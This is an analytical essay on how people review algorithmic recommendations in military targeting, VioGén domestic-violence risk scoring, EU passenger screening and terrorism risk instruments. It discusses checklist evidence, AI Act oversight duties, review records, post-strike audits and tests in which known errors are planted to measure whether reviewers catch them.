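The best evidence that a written aid can help people under acute pressure comes from surgery. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a trial in which 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned each team to handle half its crises with checklists and half from memory.

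The teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists available and 23 per cent when working from memory. After adjustment for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

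The trial is strong evidence that a list can help people in an emergency. It applies best to agreed steps that people forget under stress, such as comparing a location with the no-strike list. But the researchers measured whether teams took steps that medicine had already established as right. A surgical team can see that the patient is bleeding, whereas the officer has to work out whether the description "weapons storage" is true, and the trial offers no evidence that a list improves that kind of judgement.

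How often reviewers use a checklist also matters. Hoffman explains in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that the researchers chose rare events that needed a fast, coordinated response. A nurse who hasn't seen a cardiac arrest in the operating room for years has good reason to read each line, but an officer on the sixtieth file of a shift knows the lines by heart and may stop reading them. The results therefore apply more readily to an aircrew making an occasional field estimate than to reviewers working through a queue of 1,000 recommendations.

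The consequences of stopping also differ between surgery and targeting. A patient in cardiac arrest dies if the team does nothing, so the surgical lists help people to act, and nobody in the simulated operating room had a reason to want a step left out. Most items on a targeting form exist to hold back an attack, so a commander who wants the strike will see them as obstacles.

### The argument over tempo

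The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a faster pace. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it looks ahead to AI that initiates actions while people monitor, and states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Yet it also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

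Moving from approval to monitoring would change the effect of a shortage of time. A recommendation that nobody has had time to read does not lead to a strike if a person must approve it, but it does if the system acts unless someone objects. The doctrine presents this as a possible future, and the Pentagon denies that its present tools work that way. When it announced its network of AI agents in June, it said the system would not select or strike targets autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

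Supporters of faster targeting warn that delay is dangerous. In a war between strong powers, as Talbert puts it, "slow can be dead". The Iraqi troops threatened by snipers in Mosul could not have waited while someone completed a 15-minute form. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

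Some of the time that AI saves involves no loss of judgement. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told the House armed services committee in May that good image recognition achieves little while analysts have to switch between eight disconnected screens. If joining up those screens saves four minutes per file, a commander can use that time for the review or to process more files. Advocates of speed tend to assume it will go to processing more files. Jesse Crifasi, a retired army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting, though he also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene. A unit that measures only time will see those points as delays, so units should report missed errors as well as minutes saved.

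Critics doubt that human approval means much at this pace. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that it may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs an armed services subcommittee, said in May that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate" (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

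A House bill from July would guarantee that a human makes the final decision on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A separate rule would have to set how much time and evidence that person gets, because an officer who clicks after 20 seconds has still made the final decision. Existing law offers little help here. Legal experts in a CNN report on KTVZ say the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

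Summers thinks Western militaries can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements remain human. He gives the example of a senior enemy commander who is about to leave a known compound. A strike there would be lawful, but the commander is in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them. No rule settles that choice, and Summers wants a person to make it and be accountable for it.

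To free time for such decisions, he suggests using AI as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. He concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. If an officer took 90 seconds to read the red team's objections to each recommendation, 1,000 recommendations a day would add 25 reviewer-hours. The red team would save time if it could return weak files to the analysts before an officer opened them. It would also need evidence that the targeting software hadn't used, or it would accept the same false labels.

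## Reviewing risk scores about people in policing and border security

Police and border officers who review risk scores have to judge how likely someone is to do something in the future. By contrast, whether a walled compound holds weapons is a present fact that a better image might settle. Suppose software gives a man a 14 per cent chance of attacking his former wife again. If he attacks her, the score may still have been right, because about one in seven men with that score are expected to attack again. If he leaves her alone, the reason may be that police acted on the score. A single outcome therefore reveals little about whether the score was right, and the reviewer needs to know what happened to many people with the same score.

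Douglas and colleagues criticise studies of risk tools for typically ignoring calibration, which they define as how closely predicted rates match actual ones. They report that more than half of the people a typical tool classes as high risk do not go on to offend, while about 9 per cent of those it classes as low risk do. These figures come from a 2012 review, and newer tools may do better or worse, but a reviewer should not assume that "high risk" means "will probably offend".

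A person given a risk score can also often respond to it, unlike anyone inside the compound. In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, Oswald (2018) applies old rules of English administrative law to such scores. Fairness requires officials to tell a person at least the "gist" of the case against them, in time for a reply. Where officials must give reasons, Oswald wants those reasons to show whether the human decision-maker disagreed with the algorithm and, if so, why its recommendation prevailed.

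Officers reviewing risk scores also usually have more time than people reviewing targets. They may have hours or days, and can revise a rating the next week. On a targeting form, a missing answer can be a reason to stop, because most attacks can wait. But when a woman has reported her husband for violence, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option, so missing information should not count towards a low rating.

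### Spain's police questionnaire

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to rate the danger that a woman's current or former male partner will attack her again. Police had made more than eight million assessments by January 2026 and were monitoring over 100,000 active cases, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026).

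The rating comes from a form that officers fill in. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes a version with 35 items in five groups. Officers recorded, among other things, whether the man had used a weapon, threatened to kill the woman, talked of suicide or shown extreme jealousy, and whether she had said she wanted to leave him. The program weighted each item and added up the points.

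Eticas reproduces the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total above 9.353 and up to 21.886 meant low risk, and a total above that and up to 34.715 meant medium risk. A woman with 21.8 points therefore got less protection than one with 21.9, though they were in nearly the same danger. The developers chose the cut-offs partly to miss few women in danger and partly to keep the size of each group in proportion to the police resources available for protecting them.

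The current version, VioGén-2, has been running since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). Its protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Spain's Ministry of the Interior, 2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. Officers complete the form and never hand it to the victim. They mark each item yes, no or don't know, and try to check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the alleged abuser. They have up to 72 hours to settle the answers before the report goes to the court. The system then assigns one of four risk levels, which sets the deadline for the next assessment.

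| Level | Next routine assessment due within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with court measures in force | 60 days |
| Low, without court measures | 90 days |

An officer may raise the risk level because of signs that the form doesn't capture, but may not lower it. The ministry nevertheless writes that the officer takes the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, even though an officer who thinks a rating is too high cannot change it. The rule makes sense because a wasted patrol usually does less harm than a missed attack, but each raised rating takes officers away from other women.

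The protocol also requires police to tell the victim her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to keep proof that they did. This gives her a chance to correct a wrong answer. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35 per cent of the women in the research for the earlier audit knew their score, though the sample was not representative.

VioGén-2 no longer has the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk, which held 45 per cent of active cases in 2021, when another 42 per cent were "low". Today's "low" presumably includes most women who would once have been in either group, so comparing the label across years is misleading. The new system also connects 11 court and prison databases, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). An official quoted by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025)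 says that it has new indicators and better-calibrated algorithms. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because nobody has independently audited the algorithm, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* points out.

### How often officers change the rating

Almost every account of VioGén reports that officers leave the rating unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. A decade later, officials gave the same figure to The New York Times, whose story The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for VioGén-2.

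The figure does not prove automation bias, because the officers who accept the rating already used their judgement when they filled in the form. A worried officer might tick "yes" where a colleague would tick "don't know", which raises the score without any override. Eticas' claim that officers raise ratings less often when they feel overworked is stronger evidence of a problem, since officers' workload does not change how much danger a woman is in.

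The ministry's own plans are better evidence of what the form misses. According to La Voz de Galicia, it intends to add indicators during 2026 for attempted strangulation, digital violence, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. Belén Crego, who runs VioGén, calls those threats uncommon but very important. Statistical weights for rare signs are unreliable because few past cases contain them. Until the form has these items, an officer who learns that a man tried to strangle his wife has a good reason to consider raising her risk level.

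### Reading the homicide figures

The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 85 per cent of women in active cases had such ratings in late 2024, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another Times story, published in The Star. If the two figures are comparable, women with these ratings made up 85 per cent of cases but 56 per cent of deaths, so their individual risk of being killed was less than a quarter of that for women with higher ratings. The real difference in danger may have been larger, because police protection should have prevented some deaths among the women with higher ratings.

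So the score probably does separate women by danger, but more than half of these deaths occurred in the group that got the least protection, because that group is so large. The same problem led to a dispute in Madrid. Partners or former partners killed eight women in the region in 2025, and the four who were in VioGén all had low ratings, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid estaban* (2026). A regional minister concluded in October 2026 that the algorithms "don't work" and asked for an urgent review. Four deaths are too few to show that. He also said that only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases, about 1 per cent, have the high or extreme ratings that trigger permanent surveillance, and that there is one protection officer for every 100 women. Lowering the cut-off would put more women under surveillance only if the police had the staff to provide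 it.

A higher rating may not be enough either. In April 2026 a man in Córdoba killed his former wife, Tulia, an hour before a court hearing about his latest attack. VioGén had rated her at medium risk days earlier, and a judge had ordered him to stay 500 metres away. El Español reports that she had declined a police escort to court. The 30-day reassessment interval for medium risk was too long for a danger that peaked within days. A reviewer could have asked whether any upcoming event might provoke him, and the hearing was an obvious one.

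### Matches in air passenger data

Border screening covers many more people, almost none of whom are under suspicion. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a national passenger information unit before a flight lands. The unit compares names, itineraries, payment details and other data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles of how smugglers or terrorists tend to travel. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implements the directive. On 21 June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in case C-817/19, but only on a narrow reading.

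The judges noted that at least five out of six people whom the automated systems had picked out in 2018 and 2019 turned out, after human review, to be false matches. A reviewer who passed everyone on would therefore have been wrong most of the time. The directive already required an official to examine each match individually before the unit sent it to the police. The court added several conditions for that examination:

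- States must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that officials treat similar passengers alike and do not discriminate.
- The unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether the match really concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory.
- The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
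- Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the computer's.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. A reviewer might be unable to find out why such a system matched a passenger, and the passenger might be unable to contest the match. The criteria must cover facts that count in a passenger's favour as well as facts that count against. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, although officials need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it.

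This comes close to a legal duty to use a structured decision aid, but the court left it to others to write the questions. The two kinds of match need different questions. When a name matches a police database, the reviewer can compare the date of birth and passport number. But when a passenger fits a profile, confirming that she booked late and paid in cash only repeats what the program found. The reviewer needs evidence the profile did not use, just as the compound's reviewer needs evidence other than the label.

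### Instruments for terrorism risk

Prison and probation services in several countries use VERA-2R, the second revised version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, to assess people convicted of terrorism. Like the HCR-20, it is a form of structured professional judgement. The assessor rates 34 indicators as low, moderate or high. The indicators cover beliefs and ideology, social contacts and intentions, history and capacity for violence, motivation, and protective factors such as a change of mind about violence. Eleven further items cover criminal record, personal history and mental disorder.

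Researchers find it very hard to establish whether the assessors' overall conclusions are accurate, because few people commit terrorist offences and few of those commit another. If a country released 50 such prisoners and 4 per cent reoffended, researchers would have two cases to learn from. The rarity of reoffending also increases the share of high-risk classifications that are false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 released prisoners would reoffend, and an instrument correctly classified 75 per cent of both groups. It would class 270 people as high risk, of whom 240 would not reoffend.

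In 2020 Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University reported to Australia's Department of Home Affairs on VERA-2R and another instrument. They found the theory and evidence behind the choice of factors so weak that nobody could reasonably expect either instrument to predict better than chance. Experts had used VERA-2R in proceedings concerning Abdul Nacer Benbrika, a convicted terrorist whom a court kept in prison after his sentence ended. He had a right to contest the assessment, but the government did not give his lawyers the report, which was the best material for doing so.

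The criticism concerns prediction, and a fixed list can still help staff plan supervision and ensure that an interview covers contacts, grievances and reasons for leaving a violent group. But a reviewer who receives a "high risk" rating from such an instrument should treat it as one professional's reasoned opinion and ask for the reasons, because the rating is not based on a measured probability.

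### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many police and border tools as high-risk, including those that assess whether someone may commit a crime, become a victim of one, or pose a security risk on entering the country. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

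Most of these duties concern what a reviewer is able to do, so a screen may comply even if the officer using it could reject a score but never does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a much harder test.

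The Act is hard to apply to some systems, such as VioGén-2. Spain's interior ministry stresses that the system does not learn and its cut-offs do not change with use, so Spain could argue that it is not AI under the Act. If it does count as AI, Spain would have to explain how an officer can "reverse" a rating that the protocol only lets them raise. Spain could reply that Article 14 applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

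The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the main uses of the technology, so the protection depends largely on each country's legislators. Even where the rule applies, two officers who see the same photographs and match score may make the same mistake.

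The Act's exemption for military and national security systems also applies to Article 14. For other systems, the duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2022 judgment already binds passenger information units, so they cannot wait until then.

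### Six questions for one passenger

In a hypothetical case, a passenger information unit's software gives a woman a risk score of 74 out of 100 for possible drug smuggling. The unit reviews everyone who scores 70 or more, and her flight lands in four hours.

| Question | The reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the score predict, and how often has it been right? | Drug smuggling on this trip. Last year one in ten people with 70 to 80 points was carrying drugs. |
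| What data produced it? | A one-way ticket that somebody else bought two days ago, and a customs search in 2021. |
| How old is each item, and is it still true? | The booking is current. The search is five years old, and officers found nothing. |
| What does the score omit? | She has a return ticket with another airline, and a hospital paid for both flights. |
| What would change it? | Without the old search she would have 66 points and no review. With the return ticket counted, she would have 51. |
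| What might she say, and can we check it? | That she is a surgeon on her way to a conference. The public programme lists her as a speaker. |

The reviewer lets her pass and records why. The answers also show that the software wrongly counts a fruitless search as a sign of guilt, so each time officers search her and find nothing, another search becomes more likely. Reviewers cannot fix this by clearing individual passengers, so the unit should report it to whoever maintains the criteria.

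If the reviewer had found no return ticket and could not identify the payer, the suspicion would remain but be no stronger. A few questions at passport control would then be more proportionate than a search, and the traveller could explain her trip herself.

The same questions work for reviewing a woman's VioGén risk score if the reviewer changes what happens when information is missing. Asking "What does the score omit?" might bring up a possible attempted strangulation. If the officer can't find out whether it happened, the woman should have the stronger protection until someone does.

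### Do overrides correct errors or add bias?

In the research on criminal justice and child protection described earlier, overrides often made predictions worse and sometimes fell harder on black offenders. These findings are mostly discouraging for supporters of human review, who expect officers to notice what a form leaves out. In a text on the AI Incident Database, Eticas warns that VioGén has a similar weakness, because a woman's rating may depend on which officer takes her statement if officers lack clear instructions about when to step in.

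Nobody has published the data needed to settle this for VioGén. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use the tool. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023) write in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* that research on domestic abuse has generally focused on how well the instruments predict and paid less attention to the people who apply them.

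In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with low ratings, 140 will report further harm, based on the 14 per cent rate that Spain's interior ministry has given for that level. Officers raise 5 per cent of the ratings, or 50. If they choose at random, they will reach about seven of the 140. If good information makes them right 40 per cent of the time, they will reach 20. Even if every choice were right, they would reach only 50 and leave 90 women with too little protection. When officers raise so few ratings, overrides can't make up for a score that misses many women in danger.

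Now suppose that half of the 1,000 women need an interpreter, and that 70 women in each half will suffer further harm. Officers raise the ratings of 40 women who speak fluent Spanish and ten who need an interpreter, and are right 40 per cent of the time in both groups. The overrides correct 20 errors, 16 in the first group and four in the second, but they also introduce an inequality that the score did not contain. Banning overrides would remove that inequality, but 20 women would lose protection they needed.

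A better remedy is to ask every woman the same questions about what the form omits, with an interpreter if necessary, so that officers no longer depend on what the most fluent or confident women volunteer.

Spain lets officers raise ratings but not lower them, so an officer who disbelieves a woman out of prejudice cannot reduce her rating. The same officer can still mark "no" against a threat she described, or decline to raise a rating that a colleague would have raised. Neither would count as an override, so a low override rate could reflect either bias or good judgement.

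## Recording reviews and testing whether they catch errors

Spanish police leave about 95 per cent of VioGén's ratings unchanged, but that figure doesn't show whether officers review the ratings carefully or simply accept them. The same is true of a targeting unit that approves 95 per cent of its files. To find out, the unit needs to record each review and test reviewers on cases where the correct answer is already known.

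### What the record must hold

Suppose a strike destroys the walled compound, and a month later a family reports that 11 relatives died there. An investigator has to judge the officer on the information available at the time. But newer images have since replaced the old ones, engineers have updated the software, and the officer remembers seeing munitions in the yard. Unless the unit saved the file as it was that day, the investigator can only judge with hindsight.

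| What to save | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as the screen displayed it, with its score and any warnings | What the officer saw, and which alerts somebody dismissed |
| The model's version, settings and cut-off score | Whether the software had a fault that also affects other files |
| Each answer, with its evidence, author and time | Whether the officer had a source independent of the system |
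| Relevant material that the system held but did not display | Whether the officer or the display was at fault |
| Time spent, the deadline, and the number of files that shift | Whether anyone could have done the job properly |
| Dissent, in the dissenter's own words | Whether somebody noticed the problem, and who overruled them |
| The decision, its reasons and the person who made it | Who answers for it |
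| The outcome, added later | Whether the label was true and whom the attack harmed |

The software can save most of this information automatically. Officers should have to type only their evidence, their reasons and any dissent, because an extra 30 seconds of typing per file would take more than eight hours of reviewing time a day at a headquarters that handles 1,000 recommendations daily. If someone corrects an answer later, the system should keep the original and add the correction with its own time and author.

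The unit also has to keep its files on the recommendations its reviewers rejected, even though no family will ask about them. Without those files, it cannot work out how often reviewers turn down good recommendations.

The model's version is easy to leave out of a review record. If an update in March made the software confuse water tanks with rockets, investigators would need to find every file that the March version processed. A unit can record the version only if the supplier discloses it, and American buying rules do little to ensure disclosure. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning documents that the Pentagon requires for software. They found weak or missing instructions on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and handling performance that drifts over time. Supplementary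 guidance filled some of the gaps. Lugo and Davis examined paperwork rather than a real programme, so a well-run programme may do better than its instructions require.

The file should have a separate entry for dissent, because the final decision doesn't show it. If an imagery analyst thought a truck was delivering flour and the officer disagreed, the file should include both views, and the analyst should be able to enter hers without the officer's permission.

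### Strikes that nobody can trace to the software

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces began striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the command had used computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to find possible threats. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence that did not explain how the killing had happened.

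When reporters asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" that it had, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and reports that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. An investigator could therefore complete such an assessment honestly and find no indication of AI. The second answer concerns only whether one strike belonged to one batch, but two years after a death it had acknowledged, the command could not match the strike to its own list.

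A label that stays with the intelligence would help later investigators. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated products, but it won't help them if analysts copy a picture's caption into a target file without the disclosure.

### The inspector general's review and the September hearing

The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce harm to civilians and respond better when it occurs. The department's inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2026) reported on 13 May that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. Most of the work was well advanced in February 2025, but officials then proposed cutting the programme, and several parts of the department stopped staffing or funding it before anyone announced a decision.

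Several of the inspectors' findings concern records. The Army was building a shared database in which every command would report civilian harm in the same format, but stopped funding it after users who tested it found it unusable. The Joint Staff's 2024 instruction on civilian harm also lacks a standard list of questions for the teams that assess a reported death, although the plan had called for such minimum standards. Two commands investigating similar strikes can therefore ask different questions, and neither has to ask about AI. The Joint Staff also did not settle how certain an officer must be before declaring positive identification, so the same entry in two files may reflect different levels of confidence. The Department of Defense OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* covers that problem, but the final version is classified.

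The department also had trouble recording its own progress. Offices reported their own results in a tracking tool, and a policy official told the inspectors that its data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified what the commands reported, but the inspectors could not get into the tool to check.

Poor records can leave a command unable to show that it followed the rules, even when it did. In a 2021 evaluation, inspectors concluded that Central Command's units had followed the required procedures before strikes, but casualty paperwork was so patchy that the command could not show that they had complied with policy.

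The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law on civilian harm, saying that the department already complies. On the day the findings became public, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on civilian sites, according to The Intercept (2026). If so, the outcome entry will stay blank for many of the strikes where it matters most.

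Congress returned to the subject on 16 September with a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which cannot advance legislation. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers. Oliverio reports that witnesses doubted that human approval ensures control and argued that somebody must be able to audit decisions afterwards. They also said that little can be established about whether AI contributed to a particular harm. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week later Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about AI-assisted operations that may have gone wrong. Any inquiry into them would depend on records that the military may never have made.

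### Whom the record protects

Sceptics can object that better records mainly help the institution that keeps them. Officers write the entries, lawyers use them to show that everybody followed the procedure, and secrecy laws stop the victims' families from seeing them.

In May 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian whom US forces had mistaken for an al-Qaeda target. US Central Command (CENTCOM) admitted the mistake but concluded that the strike had complied with the law of war. It withheld many of the facts as classified, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion. The military also rejected all 14 reports of civilian harm that it had assessed for Iraq and Syria in 2022, and its annual report gave neither dates nor places. Twelve of those reports came from Airwars, which learned which ones only after it asked. In its *U.S. Central Command Civilian Harm Report*,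 CENTCOM says its findings can differ from those of outside groups because it uses intelligence that the public cannot see, which may well be true but which outsiders cannot test.

A detailed record can also shift the blame downwards. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when the whole system fails. A file showing only that a captain clicked "approve" after 20 seconds makes her look careless. If it also shows that she had 400 files that shift, the inquiry has to consider who assigned them. This is why workload and deadlines belong in the record along with the answers.

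The objection is valid for records that only the chain of command can read, but it is a poor reason to keep fewer records. The Masto investigation at least established that he was the wrong man, while al-Rawi's family still does not know how the car became a target. A force can give an inspector from outside the command full access and publish the date, place and finding of every assessment without revealing an intelligence source. It can also publish how often its reviewers catch planted mistakes.

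### Post-strike audits

Investigations usually begin with a complaint, so they miss strikes in places where nobody can complain. They also miss strikes that bypassed the review. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) argues that the main failing in the air war against Islamic State was that units bypassed a disciplined targeting process. Deliberate strikes require at least 24 hours of preparation, but self-defence strikes fall outside the targeting manual, and American forces sometimes claimed self-defence when the threat was far from clear. The article proposes audits after strikes to deter this.

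An auditor could draw strikes at random, including those with no reported casualties, and compare each record with the video and radio traffic to check whether anybody was about to attack friendly troops and whether the officer answered the questions before or after the weapon was released. The sample need not be large. If 5 per cent of a unit's strikes carry a false self-defence label, an auditor who examines 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

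Different people can use the same records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the person who corrects single outputs in real time, the developers who watch for patterns across many cases, and the compliance staff who enforce the rules. The developers, for instance, might notice that a run of false labels began with one update.

### The surgical safety checklist

Complete records still do not show that a form works. Surgery offers the clearest warning, because researchers could count deaths.

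In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a study of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and some governments required it.

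Ontario was one of the places that pushed for the use of surgical checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 Ontario hospitals introduced checklists with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

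Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group, so other improvements could have produced the fall in the first study. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced the checklist with training and feedback, while many Ontario hospitals were responding to a government plan to publish their compliance. Patients in Ontario were already much less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. Urbach and colleagues found that the odds of death after the change were 0.91 times those before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03, so their data are still compatible with a fall of up to a fifth.

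The most important explanation for targeting is that recorded use may differ from real use. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but in a commentary on the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape wrote that many teams had probably not really used it. Nobody observed those operations, but researchers have observed others. In a study published in 2013, Sharon Pickering and colleagues attended 294 operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the first incision in 87 per cent of operations, but communicated all the required information in only 55 per cent of those pauses. They attempted the final check, before the patient leaves the room, in 9 per cent of operations. Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital and found that no team had completed every check required before incision, although the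 records showed full compliance.

A Norwegian trial suggests that the checklist can work. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical units in two hospitals in random order, which makes a general improvement over time a less likely explanation for the results. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant.

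A targeting unit's report that 100 per cent of forms are complete is the same kind of evidence as Ontario's compliance figures. The unit rarely learns what a rejected building contained, so it can't count outcomes either and has to test its reviewers directly.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known false recommendation that testers place among the others to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports already use a similar test, in which software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and the screener learns at once whether he or she spotted it.

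A targeting unit could run the test as follows:

1. People outside the unit take old files and build in one fault each, such as an image from last year, a phone that has changed hands, or an intercept that merely repeats the software's flag.
2. Two experienced analysts with plenty of time check that a reviewer could find each fault from the material on the screen. A reviewer can't catch an error in the legal definition of a target, so that kind of error needs a different test.
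3. The testers mix the seeded files with sound ones whose answers they also know, and place them in an ordinary shift's work.
4. Reviewers get credit for a catch only if they stop the file and name the right fault.
5. The testers tell each reviewer the result and delete the seeded files from every system that received them.

A seeded file in a live queue must never reach a weapon. It could also leave a false entry in a database that turns up months later as evidence for a real target. The system has to remove the file as soon as the reviewer decides, and the unit has to test this removal before anything else. If engineers can't guarantee this removal, the unit should replay old files in an exercise instead.

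Test results depend on how often errors appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A training day on which every second file contains an error will therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are in routine work. If one file in every 100 were seeded with an error, a headquarters with 1,000 recommendations a day would need five days to collect 50 results.

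### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50 seeded errors. Their observed rate is 80 per cent, but another 50 files might have produced 36 catches or 44. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials it is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

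With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95 per cent confidence), this comes to 0.779 ± 0.109, or roughly 67 to 89 per cent. If 264 of each day's 1,000 recommendations were false, as in the earlier classifier example, reviewers would miss between about 29 and 87 of them. Catching 400 out of 500 would narrow the range to between 76 and 83 per cent. Even a perfect score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93 per cent.

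The calculation treats every seeded file as an independent trial of equal difficulty, which is rarely quite true. If five reviewers handle ten files each and one of them is exhausted, the real uncertainty is wider than calculated. The average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of error. If testers plant ten errors of each of five kinds, and reviewers catch every old image, wrong coordinate, shared name and second-hand phone but miss all ten recycled intercepts, the score is also 40 out of 50. The unit then has an urgent problem with the question on its form that covers recycled intercepts, which a general reminder to be careful would not fix.

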